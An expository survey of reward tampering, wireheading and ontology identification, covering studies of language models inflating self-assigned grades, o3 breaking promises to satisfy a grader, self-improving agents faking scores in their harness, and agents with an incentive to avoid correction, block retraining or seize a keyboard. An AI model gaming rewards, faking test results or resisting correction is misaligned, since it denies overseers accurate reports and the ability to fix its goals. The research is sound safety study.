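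Ring and Orseau support these results with arguments that are less rigorous than proofs. They also consider a version in which the environment can alter the agent's code. In a simple case of this version, the best reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like one whose only task is to survive, because once its reward is fixed at the maximum, it can lose reward only if something changes its code.

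### Tampering in trained systems

Reward tampering means raising the score by changing the sensor, signal or code that produces it. An older name, wireheading, comes from experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains and neglected to eat. Ring and Orseau's agents tamper because they are defined to maximize their scores. A policy trained with reward does not necessarily pursue reward, so experiments are needed to find out whether trained systems also tamper.

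Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested about the simplest delusion box possible. They trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarize news stories in a sentence. Training lasted 500 rounds, under three conditions:

- **Control:** an outside check of the answer set the reward.
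- **Honest:** the model also graded its own answer from 0 to 1, but the outside check still set the reward.
- **Selfgrade:** the model's own grade was the reward.

The Honest and Selfgrade conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them should come from the model's control over its reward. On summaries, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. With the outside check alone, accuracy was about 0.20. Self-assigned grades for summaries exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they set the reward and by about 0.55 when they did not. More than half of the 0.92 gap was therefore ordinary overconfidence, and control over the reward added roughly 0.37.

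Grade inflation was much smaller for film reviews, at about 0.20, probably because right and wrong answers are clearer there. Mistral inflated its grades but still got 75% of the arithmetic right, so a model can do useful work while tampering with its grades.

Training made high grades more likely because they earned high rewards, without these models needing to plan anything. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether a model's expectations about reward affect its choices. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training and trained copies of each on invented documents. One copy's documents described an automatic grader that rewards finishing the task, while company leaders prefer honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. Each copy then had to choose between finishing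 a coding task and keeping a promise to a supervisor.

A version from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time when it had learned the opposite. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. So more reinforcement learning had made the model more sensitive to what it expected the grader to reward. That makes it more like Ring and Orseau's agent, although the models in this test did not alter the grader.

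The test closest to a spoofed camera is a small grid game in which an agent should water tomatoes but can step on a bucket that makes every tomato look watered. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) reports that GPT-5-mini averaged a visible reward of 13.26, while its score for real watering was 3.41. The researchers deliberately did not tell the model what the task was, so confusion may explain some of this gap.

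AI systems also tamper with code when no experimenter has set a trap. Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, examined five systems that repeatedly rewrite the software around a language model and keep the versions that score well. They illustrate the problem with a two-line edit that replaces the measured accuracy with a perfect 1.0. An AI auditor flagged tampering in 18% to 85% of iterations, depending on the system. These rates cover score-faking and other offenses, such as using data without permission. In tests with planted examples, the auditor located 75% of the tampering and wrongly flagged 6% of harmless edits.

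### Scoring the modeled world instead

A cup factory illustrates what changes if the objective scores the world instead of sensor readings. Suppose a robot arm makes 10 cups a day and a camera above the shelf counts them. Taping a picture of a full warehouse over the lens makes the counter report 1,000. If the arm then keeps working, it makes only 8 cups a day, because it can no longer spot a jammed mold. Assume the arm's world model predicts all of this correctly.

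| Plan for the day | Score on readings (cups reported) | Score on the modeled world (cups made) |
|---|---|---|
| Work normally | 10 | 10 |
| Cover the camera and stop work | 1,000 | 0 |
| Cover the camera and keep working | 1,000 | 8 |

An agent that scores readings covers the camera and has no reason to make another cup, while an agent that scores the modeled world keeps making cups. The two can have identical world models, and both can predict that if the camera is covered, the counter will report 1,000 and the shelf will be empty. They differ only in whether the objective scores the predicted reading or the predicted contents of the shelf.

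This idea underlies the model-based utility functions that Hibbard proposed as an answer to the delusion box in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). He started with the example of his own dogs. They were out of sight, but he was confident that they were resting in the kitchen, and he cared about how they were rather than what he could see or hear of them.

Hibbard's agent first spends a training period learning a model $q$ that explains its history well without being too complicated. It then switches to a utility function defined on the model's internal states. Since it can't be certain of those states, it averages over the possibilities:

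$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q)\; u_q(h, z),$$

where $h$ is the history of actions and observations, and $z$ is a possible history of the model's internal states. In the factory, $z$ would include the number of cups made. If the history made 10 cups 90% likely and none 10% likely, the score for the day would be 9.

This utility is still a function of the agent's history, as Wyeth and Hutter's are, because no agent can score the world directly. But the history includes the agent's actions, so the model can use the record of the agent taping a picture over the lens to discount the 1,000. Hibbard's result doesn't contradict Ring and Orseau's arguments, which cover utilities that depend on observations alone.

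In one of his two worked examples, the agent can directly observe a variable that keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent scores a point whenever its previous action matched the variable. If it watches the variable, it can be right on three steps out of four and guess on the other, for an average of 0.875. If it overwrites its observations, it has to guess every time and averages 0.5, so it leaves its senses alone.

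That reason disappears in a fully predictable world, where an agent with an accurate model gains nothing by continuing to look. Hibbard also acknowledges that he demonstrated the idea with examples and did not prove it for a broad class of agents. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) argues more generally that a utility function depending only on the inner state of the world gives an agent no incentive to delude itself. It notes that Hibbard considers his own functions different in spirit.

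### When the description matches nothing

Designers have to write a model-based utility function before the agent has learned its model, so they can't refer to the model's variables. Hibbard's solution is to write a specification, such as a text description or a set of images, and have an algorithm match it to some structure in the model later. In his example, utility is 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The agent would have to find both John Smith and his health in its learned model.

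Hibbard says that the specification may match nothing in the learned model, in which case the agent either fails or keeps learning in case a match appears. Even in his toy worlds, a phrase like "the environment variable that is not observed" could fit no variable or several. He thought designers of agents for the physical world would know enough about it to write specifications that work, and he assumed a matching algorithm would be available.

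Most of the difficulty lies in this assumption, because a description of a cup is not enough to work out which of a model's unlabeled numbers represent one. The standard example is a machine that should maximize the amount of diamond in the world, whatever variables its model turns out to use.

### Judging the future by the present objective

If the system scores the cups in its model of the world, the arm gains nothing by covering the camera. But the arm might also be able to edit the scoring code so that each cup counts as 100. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyze this separately from tampering with the objective's inputs. Their remedy, which they trace to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, is for the system to judge every future outcome by its current objective.

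Let $S_t$ be the world state at time $t$ and $\theta_t$ the settings of the objective at that time. A standard reinforcement-learning agent planning at time $k$ maximizes the first of these sums, and the modified agent maximizes the second:

$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\, \theta_t) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\, \theta_k).$$

Under the first sum, editing the code turns 10 cups into a score of 1,000. Under the second, the current code scores the plan, even if the plan is to edit that code, so the score is 10, minus any cups lost while the arm was editing. The planning robots in the previous section already work this way, since their current cost function scores every forecast.

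Everitt and colleagues illustrate the effect in a grid world where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want one point for each diamond and minus one for each rock, but the starting objective mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent passes a user, the user corrects the mistake. Two other squares let the agent flip the reward settings itself. A standard agent sets both rewards to plus one and collects everything, so a diamond and a rock together score 2 when the intended score is 0.

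An agent that judges by its present objective has no use for those squares. Whether it avoids the user depends on how it plans. If it takes into account that a corrected objective would change its later actions, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. If it plans as though its present objective will always guide it, it doesn't avoid the user, accepts the correction and collects diamonds.

So the remedy for tampering can give an agent a reason to protect its objective from the people who wrote it. Hibbard proved a related result, that an agent will never replace its utility function if it changes itself only when the change is a strict gain by that function. He found this reassuring because such an agent will not rewrite itself into a deluded one. But that reassurance depends on the designers having chosen the right objective, and if they made a mistake, the agent's refusal to replace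 its utility function is one source of resistance to correction.

The agent that ignores future changes avoids this, but it doesn't guard its objective against accidents either. The guarantee for it holds only if the objective scores only world states and affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people can read the objective, for example, an agent might gain by changing it to appear more cooperative.

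### A wrong belief about the world

Neither remedy helps if the agent is mistaken about what is happening. On *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, a web page about his proposal, Hibbard gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself trying to dry his hair. He considers this a much simpler failure than wireheading.

In the factory, a fairly small mistake in the arm's model is enough to make it cover the camera. Suppose the arm learned its model from recordings in which the counter was always right, and the model gives a probability $p$ that a count of 1,000 means 1,000 cups, even with a picture over the lens. Covering the camera and stopping work then has an expected score of $1{,}000p$, against 10 for a day of making cups with the camera uncovered. The arm covers the camera if $p$ is above 1%, even though its objective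 is about cups and it isn't trying to deceive itself. If the designers cap the score at 12 cups a day, the most the factory could make, $p$ has to exceed 83%. A cap like this helps a lot, but only where people know what is physically possible.

Everitt and colleagues add that an objective based on an agent's beliefs works only if it interprets those beliefs correctly. One model might represent 90% confidence that the cup is in the box as (0.9, 0.1), while a retrained model represents the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). An objective that still treats the first number as the probability that the cup is in the box would reward the opposite behavior, although nothing on the table has changed.

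An agent that foresees this has a reason to prevent the retraining, or to make sure that someone updates the objective along with the model. If engineers replace a robot's encoder, as Zholus and colleagues did, updating the objective means working out again how a new set of unlabeled numbers represents the cup.

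## Why a goal does not attach itself to a learned model: the diamond example

If designers can't find a cup in a learned model, the reason might just be that a cup is hard to define exactly. In *Diamond maximizer* (2015), a page on the reference site Arbital, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky avoided this difficulty by posing a problem about diamond, which can be defined exactly. The task is to write a program that, given unlimited computing power, would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond.

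The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms that share electrons with exactly four other carbon atoms. A carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons, whatever its number of neutrons. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, adds the count up over time, so the score for a whole history of the universe is

$$U = \int N(t)\, dt ,$$

where $N(t)$ is the number of carbon atoms with four such bonds at time $t$.

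People often blame the difficulty of giving machines human priorities on how complicated those priorities are. Yudkowsky therefore chose a goal that nobody has but that can be stated in two sentences, filling the universe with diamond. If designers still can't specify a program that pursues it, something besides complexity is in the way. A simplified version of the problem also puts the computer beyond the reach of anything in the physical world and leaves out rival agents. Yudkowsky thinks the main difficulty left in that version is probably ontology identification, which means finding how a model represents the things an objective is meant to be about.

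### No place in the program where the diamonds are counted

AIXI, the ideal agent that weighs every program that could be producing its percepts, seems a natural starting point. To make it pursue diamond, the designers would replace the reward in its formula with an amount of diamond:

$$V(\pi) = \sum_q w_q \, N(q, \pi).$$

Here $w_q$ is the weight of program $q$, and $N(q,\pi)$ is the total amount of diamond in the world that $q$ describes if the agent follows policy $\pi$. AIXI already supplies the weights but not $N$, which has to take an arbitrary program and return a quantity of diamond.

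Suppose two programs predict a webcam's output equally well. One keeps a list of atoms and labels each with its number of protons, so carbon is 6. A function that looks for diamond by counting 6s bonded to four other 6s works on this program. The other program numbers the elements alphabetically, so 6 is arsenic and the same function counts arsenic atoms. Because the two programs make identical predictions, no webcam data can show which numbering is right.

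Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* gives a more extreme case. A program could predict the webcam by simulating a large universe in which an advanced civilization evolves and has a motive to predict the webcam. To extract the amount of diamond, the function would have to decode that universe, find the civilization, read its thoughts, and locate a concept resembling diamond. Even then, it would succeed only if somebody there had already worked out the total. This is far-fetched, but AIXI's hypotheses include such programs, so $N$ would have to handle them.

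### An agent that counts only fundamental carbon

The designers could instead allow only hypotheses that contain a readable list of atoms. Arbital describes such an agent, AIXI-atomic. Each of its hypotheses is a simulated universe of classical atoms, roughly as physicists pictured them in 1900. A carbon atom is an entry with the number 6, followed by a list of the atoms bonded to it, so diamond is easy to count.

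Arbital makes the generous assumptions that the simulated physics reproduces everything the programmers had observed when they built the agent, and that a fixed rule converts simulated light striking the webcam into predicted webcam data.

The agent then runs in the actual universe, where atoms have nuclei and obey quantum mechanics. It sees the results of nuclear physics experiments, but none of its hypotheses contains a nucleus. However, a universe of classical atoms can contain a computer that simulates quantum physics. The simplest hypothesis that still fits is that an enormous computer of this kind is running a simulation and feeding the results to the webcam. AIXI-atomic now chooses actions to increase the amount of diamond outside this imaginary computer. Arbital doesn't predict what the agent would do, and nothing in the setup gives the agent a reason to make diamonds in the actual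 universe.

Letting the agent consider quantum universes doesn't help if the counting function stays the same. A quantum universe contains no entries of type 6, so the function returns the same constant $c$ for it whatever the agent does. Let $p$ be the probability of a universe with fundamental carbon atoms, and let $N_A(a)$ be the diamond expected there after action $a$. If actions don't affect $p$, then

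$$\text{score}(a) - \text{score}(b) = \big[p N_A(a) + (1-p)c\big] - \big[p N_A(b) + (1-p)c\big] = p\,\big[N_A(a) - N_A(b)\big].$$

A smaller $p$ shrinks the difference but never reverses it. Even if $p$ is one in a billion, the agent ranks its actions exactly as it would if it were certain that carbon atoms were fundamental. Evidence about nuclei changes the agent's beliefs, but its goal still concerns worlds that almost certainly don't exist.

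A person who liked diamonds and then learned about nuclei would decide that a carbon atom had been a nucleus with six protons all along. Arbital calls getting an agent to make this adjustment the utility rebinding problem, and says it has no candidate formula for it. Writing today's physics into the hypotheses would avoid this failure, but people have known about quantum fields for only about a century, and something else may underlie them.

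A robot with a more modest goal might just stop working when its world model changes. In *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012), the essayist Wei Dai imagines a robot that collects loose change around its owner's house and has a utility function defined over everyday objects. A prankster upgrades its world model to particle physics. The utility function receives particles where it expects objects with shapes and colors, so it returns an error and the robot crashes. A crash is the better of the two outcomes because the owner will notice it.

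### Why a robot meets the problem before it finds new physics

A practical machine would not model the world atom by atom. According to Arbital, it would probably have something like a multi-level map, which represents an airplane by its wings for aerodynamics and by its atoms for chemistry. The machine is likely to find a more efficient way to represent diamond in such a map long before it makes any discovery about what diamond consists of.

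A gem-sorting robot's early model might represent a stone as a bright patch with a position. After more training, it might represent facets and how they bend light, and no longer have a variable for the patch. A score that counted bright patches would then have nothing to count, even though the physics hasn't changed. Constantin had this kind of change in mind, and Zholus and colleagues made one when they replaced their encoder.

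Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, observed that engineers could still avoid the problem by hand, because they either designed the model or controlled its training. This remains true of robot arms whose engineers freeze the encoder and choose when to replace it. If a machine kept revising its representation while it worked, someone would have to check the objective after every revision.

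### De Blanc's map from new states to old ones

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes the ontological crisis an agent faces when it replaces its model with a better one and its utility function is no longer well defined. De Blanc proposes keeping the old utility function and translating each state of the new model back into the old model's terms.

He works with finite-state models. The world is in one of a fixed number of hidden states. After each action $x$, a table $T^x$ gives the probability of each next hidden state, and another table $A$ gives the observation that each state produces. The agent's possible actions and observations stay the same when the model changes.

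A map $\phi$ gives, for each new state $s$, the probability that it corresponds to each old state $o$. The translated utility is the average of the old utilities:

$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_o \phi(o \mid s)\, U_{\text{old}}(o).$$

To find $\phi$ without anyone naming the states, de Blanc compares how the two models behave. He adds a second map, $\psi$, from old states to new ones, and looks for the pair that best lets each model stand in for the other. For example, an engineer could translate a new state into old terms, predict the effect of an action with the old model, and translate the result back. This should agree with the new model's own prediction. The predicted observations should agree too. With 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one, the quantity to minimize is

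$$\sum_x \Big[ D(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi T_0^x \phi) + D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x \psi) \Big] + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 \phi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 \psi).$$

$D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another. It is zero when they agree.

De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent can step left or right, and it sees whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its model has four squares, and its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. A search program ran ten times, starting from random maps, and the table gives the best result. The last column applies the same map to a different goal, under which the old squares are worth 0, 1, 2 and 3 from left to right.

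| New square | Corresponds to old square | Goal: stand at the right end | Goal: the further right, the better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

For de Blanc's own goal, the program found the obvious answer without being told which squares corresponded. The scores in the last column are less satisfactory. Someone who valued each step to the right equally would probably want 0, 0.75, 1.5, 2.25 and 3. Under the translated scores, the agent on square 4 would give up a certain score of 2 for an even chance of square 3 or square 5, which averages 2.25. Under the evenly spaced scores it would be indifferent, so the translation has introduced a risk preference that nobody chose.

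Averaging causes a more serious problem. An average can't be lower than the lowest number in it, so no new state can score worse than the worst old one. Suppose the robot arm's first model has a single state for hitting a hand, scored at minus 10,000, and its second model distinguishes a bruised hand from a crushed one. The map can't score the crushed hand below minus 10,000, which is the same score the bruised hand gets.

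The method also can't separate states that differ only in ways the agent can neither observe nor affect. For example, a locked drawer might hold either a diamond or a glass copy. If the two cases look the same and respond to every action in the same way, a map that swaps them fits as well as the correct one, and the agent could end up valuing the glass after the translation. Richer models would help, since a machine that can weigh or scratch the stone would predict different results for diamond and glass.

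De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it is not practical for large models. Even the corridor produced several local optima, maps that no small change improves although a better map exists. Two models with a million states each would need a map with a trillion entries. He also assumed that programmers write the first model by hand, so they can read it and assign the utilities. Soares considers the work preliminary and the problem still open.

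Later work has looked for simpler translations. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines a linear ontology translation, which converts one model's list of features into another's by taking weighted sums. If such a translation exists, an objective that is a weighted sum of the old features becomes a weighted sum of the new ones. This takes far fewer resources than a table of states, but two learned models may not be related so simply.

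People seem to manage with a rough version of de Blanc's idea. Dai suggests that they keep their everyday picture of objects and persons, value things in those terms, and consult physics only when it improves a prediction. This spares them from deciding which movements of particles amount to pain. Dai doubts that the habit would survive a future with copied or merged minds. A robot could likewise predict with its new model and score outcomes with its old one, but it would still need a map between the two.

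### A more structured language for hypotheses

Arbital considers limiting AIXI's hypotheses to a language that designers can search, such as dynamic Bayesian networks, which are diagrams with arrows showing which variables influence which others over time. In a rich enough language, the best hypothesis might already contain diamond as a category, even if only as number 803,844 on a long list.

The designers could then find it by matching a description, as Hibbard proposed. Arbital's example is a search for things made of six X near six Y and six Z, where each thing shares some of its X with four similar things arranged in a tetrahedron. X, Y and Z would turn out to be electrons, protons and neutrons. Since the description doesn't use a category number, the designers can repeat the search whenever the model changes. This improves on AIXI-atomic, whose counting function worked for only one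 representation.

The description still depends on a good guess about how the model represents carbon. It matches nothing in a model that treats diamonds as hard, shiny stones. The model might also represent its surroundings by simulating some other program, which would hide the atoms again. The description is also slightly wrong, because about 1% of natural carbon atoms have a seventh neutron. A search that follows the description literally rejects those atoms and any atom bonded to one, so it misses roughly 5% of an ordinary diamond.

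The hope that different models will share a category has some mathematical support. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents that make the same predictions about two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but explain them with different hidden variables. They call a hidden variable a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once the variable is known, $X_1$ gives no further information about $X_2$.
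- **Redundancy:** either part alone is enough to work out the variable.

The temperature of a gas is roughly such a variable. An observer can determine it from any sizable portion of the gas, and once the temperature is known, the details of one portion are almost no help in predicting those of a distant one.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that if one agent's variable is a natural latent, the other agent's hidden variables determine it, provided that those hidden variables also satisfy mediation. This is because any information shared by the two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$, has to pass through the other agent's variables, and a variable that can be read from either part alone is shared information. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no weaker conditions give this guarantee, because the other agent could always use $X_1$ or $X_2$ itself as its hidden variable.

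The result tolerates small errors. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side came up more often in the first. Knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about that answer, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits.

The theorem helps more with identifying diamond than with measuring how much there is. If a jeweler cuts a stone in two, either half is enough to identify the stone as diamond, and beyond that the details of one half reveal little about the other. So the kind of material plausibly qualifies. The number of bonded atoms doesn't, because one half doesn't show how big the other is. A designer would have to compute the total from many local judgments about material.

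Natural latents don't always exist, and the theorem doesn't give a method for finding the function that connects the two models. Finding it in a trained network is an experimental problem.

### Pointing at the causes of labeled pictures

Designers who can't describe diamond could supply examples. *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* (Yudkowsky, 2016) discusses a teacher who shows a system objects labeled as strawberries or not strawberries. The system receives only pixels, but the teacher means the fruit that caused them. If the world model represents causes, the designers can make the goal refer to the cause of the labeled pictures. Then a photograph of a strawberry taped over the lens doesn't count as a strawberry, and the designers don't have to guess how the model represents a strawberry or a diamond.

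Every picture has many causes, including the lamp, the camera and the person who set out the stone. Adding pictures of glass and of printed photographs of diamonds rules out some of these. But the labels also depend on the teacher's judgment. Suppose the teacher labels 1,000 stones and mistakes two good imitations for diamonds. The concept "diamond" fits 998 labels, while "stone that this teacher would take for a diamond" fits all 1,000. A learner that picks the closest fit will choose the second concept, and a planner that pursues it could achieve its goal by making fakes that fool the teacher.

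Arbital describes a stranger worry, from the researcher Paul Christiano, about agents advanced enough to reason about distant superintelligences. These superintelligences could simulate many copies of the agent and so choose the most probable cause of the pictures it sees. No current robot reasons this way, so the labeler's mistakes are more urgent.

A commenter on the Arbital page thinks the diamond example makes the problem look odder than it is. It encourages people to specify a model of the world by hand and define diamond within it, which the commenter thinks obviously won't work. On this view, a system that first learned from perception what a word refers to could use the same process again after its model of physics changed. Its beliefs about the referent would probably adjust along with its other beliefs.

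This is a good argument for storing a way of finding diamond instead of a fixed location in one model. It also makes the first round of learning more important, because a process that settled on convincing fakes would find them again in the new model. The commenter accepts that getting agents to care about things in the world is a real problem, and objects mainly to this way of describing it.

### Asking the programmers

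If a search returns several candidates for diamond, the system could ask which one its programmers meant. Arbital recommends this over pursuing a weighted mixture of the candidates, especially when they call for different plans. It also suggests that engineers may avoid the worst of the problem in practice if the system uses known algorithms and its representation changes slowly enough for people to keep up.

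The system would still have to find the programmers in its model of the world. If its objective describes them as made of carbon atoms and its new model contains only quantum fields, it has the same problem with people that it had with diamonds. If the designers instead define the programmers as whatever types on a certain keyboard, the answers are just another sensor reading, and an agent that prefers some answers to others has a reason to take over the keyboard.

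Even if the system could reliably consult its programmers, some questions would not be factual ones. A model that represents only whole atoms has one kind of carbon, while a model that includes neutrons distinguishes carbon-14 from ordinary carbon-12. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons but forms the same kinds of bonds, and physics doesn't determine whether a diamond maximizer should count it. Yudkowsky's definition counts it by allowing any number of neutrons, but only someone who already knew about neutrons could have written that clause.

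Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, in the sense of how much people should care about it. Someone who redefines "person" in terms of brain regions and mental abilities has to choose which combinations qualify. Even if every fact about the chimpanzee's brain is known, that choice determines whether it counts as a person. An automatic rebinding formula would also involve such choices.

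The robot arm's designers could face this problem with the word "hand". They set a penalty of 10,000 for striking a person, and their first model put anything hand-shaped that reached across the table into a single category. A better model might separate bare hands, empty gloves and artificial hands. De Blanc's map would score an artificial hand by how it moves and looks, which may well be enough to give it the full penalty. The empty glove might get the full penalty for the same reason, though the designers never decided that either should.

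## Locating the intended things inside a trained model

Designers who have decided what counts as a cup, a hand and a box still have to connect those decisions to a particular trained network. They can show the network an example of the result they want, build the network from concepts that people have already named, or train it first and look for the concepts afterwards.

### Showing the arm a picture

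The easiest way to specify the goal is with a photograph of the cup in the box, because nobody has to know which numbers represent the cup. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) points out that engineers can also change the goal image without training a new reward predictor.

The drawback is that the photograph specifies everything in view. Suppose a misplaced cup changes eight of the 256 cells in V-JEPA 2's grid by one unit each, four where the cup is and four where it should be. A colleague's phone, left on the table after someone took the photograph, changes another four by the same amount. The planner minimizes the total difference from the photograph. Putting the cup in the box lowers that total by 8, and sweeping the phone off the table lowers it by another 4. If the lamp is dimmer than it was, and this shifts each of the other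 244 cells by 0.05 units, the light adds about 12 to the total, more than the cup does. That hardly matters while the arm can't affect the light, because the light adds roughly the same amount to the total for every plan. But if the arm can reach the lamp, plans that brighten it can achieve a lower total.

Changes in appearance can also make planning fail. Maes and colleagues tested planners on Push-T, a simulated task in which a pusher moves a T-shaped block into position. LeWM, a small JEPA, succeeded in 50.8% of trials with the usual colors, 12% when the pusher had a different color, and 6% when the background did. The test doesn't isolate the effect of the goal picture, so LeWM's bad predictions may account for much of the drop.

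Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Spoofing the Latent State*, isolated the effect of the goal image. They kept the model, the search and the random seed the same and changed each pixel of the goal image by at most 4 brightness levels out of 255, too little for a person to see. When the attack worked, the planner left the block next to a false target that the attacker had chosen. Random noise twice as strong did no harm, so ordinary camera noise is probably safe. But a person who approves a goal photograph by looking at it has not checked how the encoder will represent it.

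Designers can specify a goal more narrowly if they can state it as coordinates. In *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?* (2026), a small network converts a target pose into a goal latent, and planning toward that latent works about as well as planning toward a full observation of the goal. In a task with a cube, the target doesn't specify the arm's position. For this task the network also needs the current latent, presumably to fill in a sensible arm position, and leaving it out lowered the success rate by up to 10 percentage points. Coordinates leave out details like the phone and the lamp, but they can express only where things should be.

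### Building the model from named concepts

In *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models*, Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues (2026) choose the concepts before training. Their model plays grid games. An encoder network turns each image into a list of named statements, such as "the agent is in row 1, column 2", and gives each one a degree of truth between 0 and 1. The predictor applies rules that people wrote, rather than learning its own. For example, one rule is that an agent moving right ends up one cell to the right unless there is a wall.

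Goals are formulas in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "eventually" (F) and "always" (G) to the ordinary "and" ($\wedge$) and "not" ($\neg$). For the robot arm, a goal might be

$$\mathsf{F}\,\text{CupInBox} \;\wedge\; \mathsf{G}\,\neg\,\text{HandStruck}.$$

The planner adjusts the actions to make the formula as true as possible over the predicted future. Suppose the formula is "eventually cup in box, and always hand not struck", and a three-step plan has degrees of truth of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 for "cup in box" and 0.99, 0.95 and 0.9 for "hand not struck". One way to score the formula takes the highest value for "eventually" and the lowest for "always" and "and", which gives 0.9. Another multiplies probabilities as if they were independent, which gives about 0.93 and 0.85 for the two halves and about 0.79 for the whole formula. Andreoni and colleagues had to train with the multiplying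 version because the encoder never learned the concepts with the other one. For planning, the highest-and-lowest version worked better once they added random noise.

A person can read such a goal and see that it is about cups and hands. But the goal can't make the hand matter more than the cup, because doubt about either half lowers the score in the same way.

Naming an output "cup" doesn't make it respond to cups. Andreoni and colleagues labeled only whole runs, for example by whether the agent ever reached the goal, and relied on rules to work out the rest. Under one rule, if the agent tries to move right and stays where it is, the next cell is a wall. The encoder could satisfy this rule by never detecting an agent, so the team had to let the rule adjust only the wall statement. An earlier neurosymbolic system given the same rules and labels learned only some of the concepts.

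With these precautions, the system learned the concepts almost perfectly. It also planned well, solving every test case in a sliding puzzle, compared with 69% for LeWM. In a two-room game, the researchers introduced a door that opens and closes at every step and crushes an agent standing in it. After they replaced the rules and left the encoder unchanged, the system solved 94.9% of cases. LeWM solved 7.2%, but it had no information about the new door, so this is mainly evidence that correct rules are valuable and easy to swap.

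The list of concepts and the rules both have to be complete in advance. The world must also be fully predictable, with everything relevant visible in a single image. The robot arm's table stops meeting these conditions as soon as the cup drops below the rim of the box.

### Models that separate objects without naming them

A less demanding approach gives the model a format suited to objects and relies on training to fill it. *Slot-JEPA* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) starts with the V-JEPA 2.1 encoder and divides its output into 16 "slots". Each slot is a list of numbers summarizing some content and a mask showing where in the image that content appears. The lists stay fixed while the masks move, so predicting the future mostly means predicting masks. This takes about 2.5% as many numbers as the encoder's full output grid.

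The masks also allow a better measure of progress. If the cup is in cell 1 of a row of nine cells and the goal is cell 9, the current and goal masks differ in two cells. They still differ in two cells after the arm carries the cup to cell 5, so counting differences shows no progress even though the cup is halfway there. Wen and colleagues instead penalize the squared distance that the mask would have to travel, which falls from 64 to 16.

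They tried the system on 108 robot-arm cases with goal images.

| System | Reach | Pick | Rotate | Place | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 13 of 18 | 19 of 30 | 6 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 35.2% |
| V-JEPA 2.1 with Slot-JEPA's type of predictor | 16 of 18 | 22 of 30 | 13 of 30 | 12 of 30 | 58.3% |
| Slot-JEPA | 18 of 18 | 27 of 30 | 25 of 30 | 23 of 30 | 86.1% |

The new predictor accounts for about 23 percentage points of the gain, and the slots and the new distance measure together account for the other 28. The comparison probably understates the improvement, since the two weaker systems received the target's true position until the gripper was within 30 centimeters of it.

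These goals were still specified as pictures. But a designer who knew which slot held the cup could count only that slot and ignore the phone and the lamp. Someone would first have to check what the slot represents, because nothing in training ties a slot to one physical object. Wen and colleagues warn that a slot may merge several objects or split one. If a slot covers both the cup and the hand holding it, the designer can't use it to set a goal of moving one and leaving the other in place.

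### World models written as code

Language models can now write a world model as an ordinary program. In Courtis, Li and Sanner's *OPINE-World* (2026), a language model plays an unfamiliar video game and writes Python code that extracts objects from the screen, predicts the effect of each action and tests whether the goal has been reached. The system checks the program against every move so far and returns any wrong prediction as a counterexample to the language model, which then revises the code.

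On 25 games from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of games with unexplained rules, the system completed 20 with Claude Opus 4.8 and 21 with GPT-5.5. The benchmark's score for efficiency relative to people rose from 1.5% to 78.4% with Opus and from 0.5% to 84.3% with GPT-5.5.

The most relevant part for designers is how the program's list of object types grows. The program counts the effects of each action on each type of object in each context. In a world without chance, the same action on the same type of object should always have the same effect, so mixed results suggest that the program is missing a distinction. The Claude version completed 20 games with these counts and 12 without them, mostly because without them it never tried some of the actions it needed to understand.

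For the robot arm, such a system might divide the type "hand" into hands and empty gloves after observing that some pull back when touched and others don't. An objective written for the old type would need an update, but the designers could read the change in the code. The goal test is equally readable. In OPINE-World, the language model has to infer the goal from the rewards it receives, but designers who already know the goal could write the test themselves.

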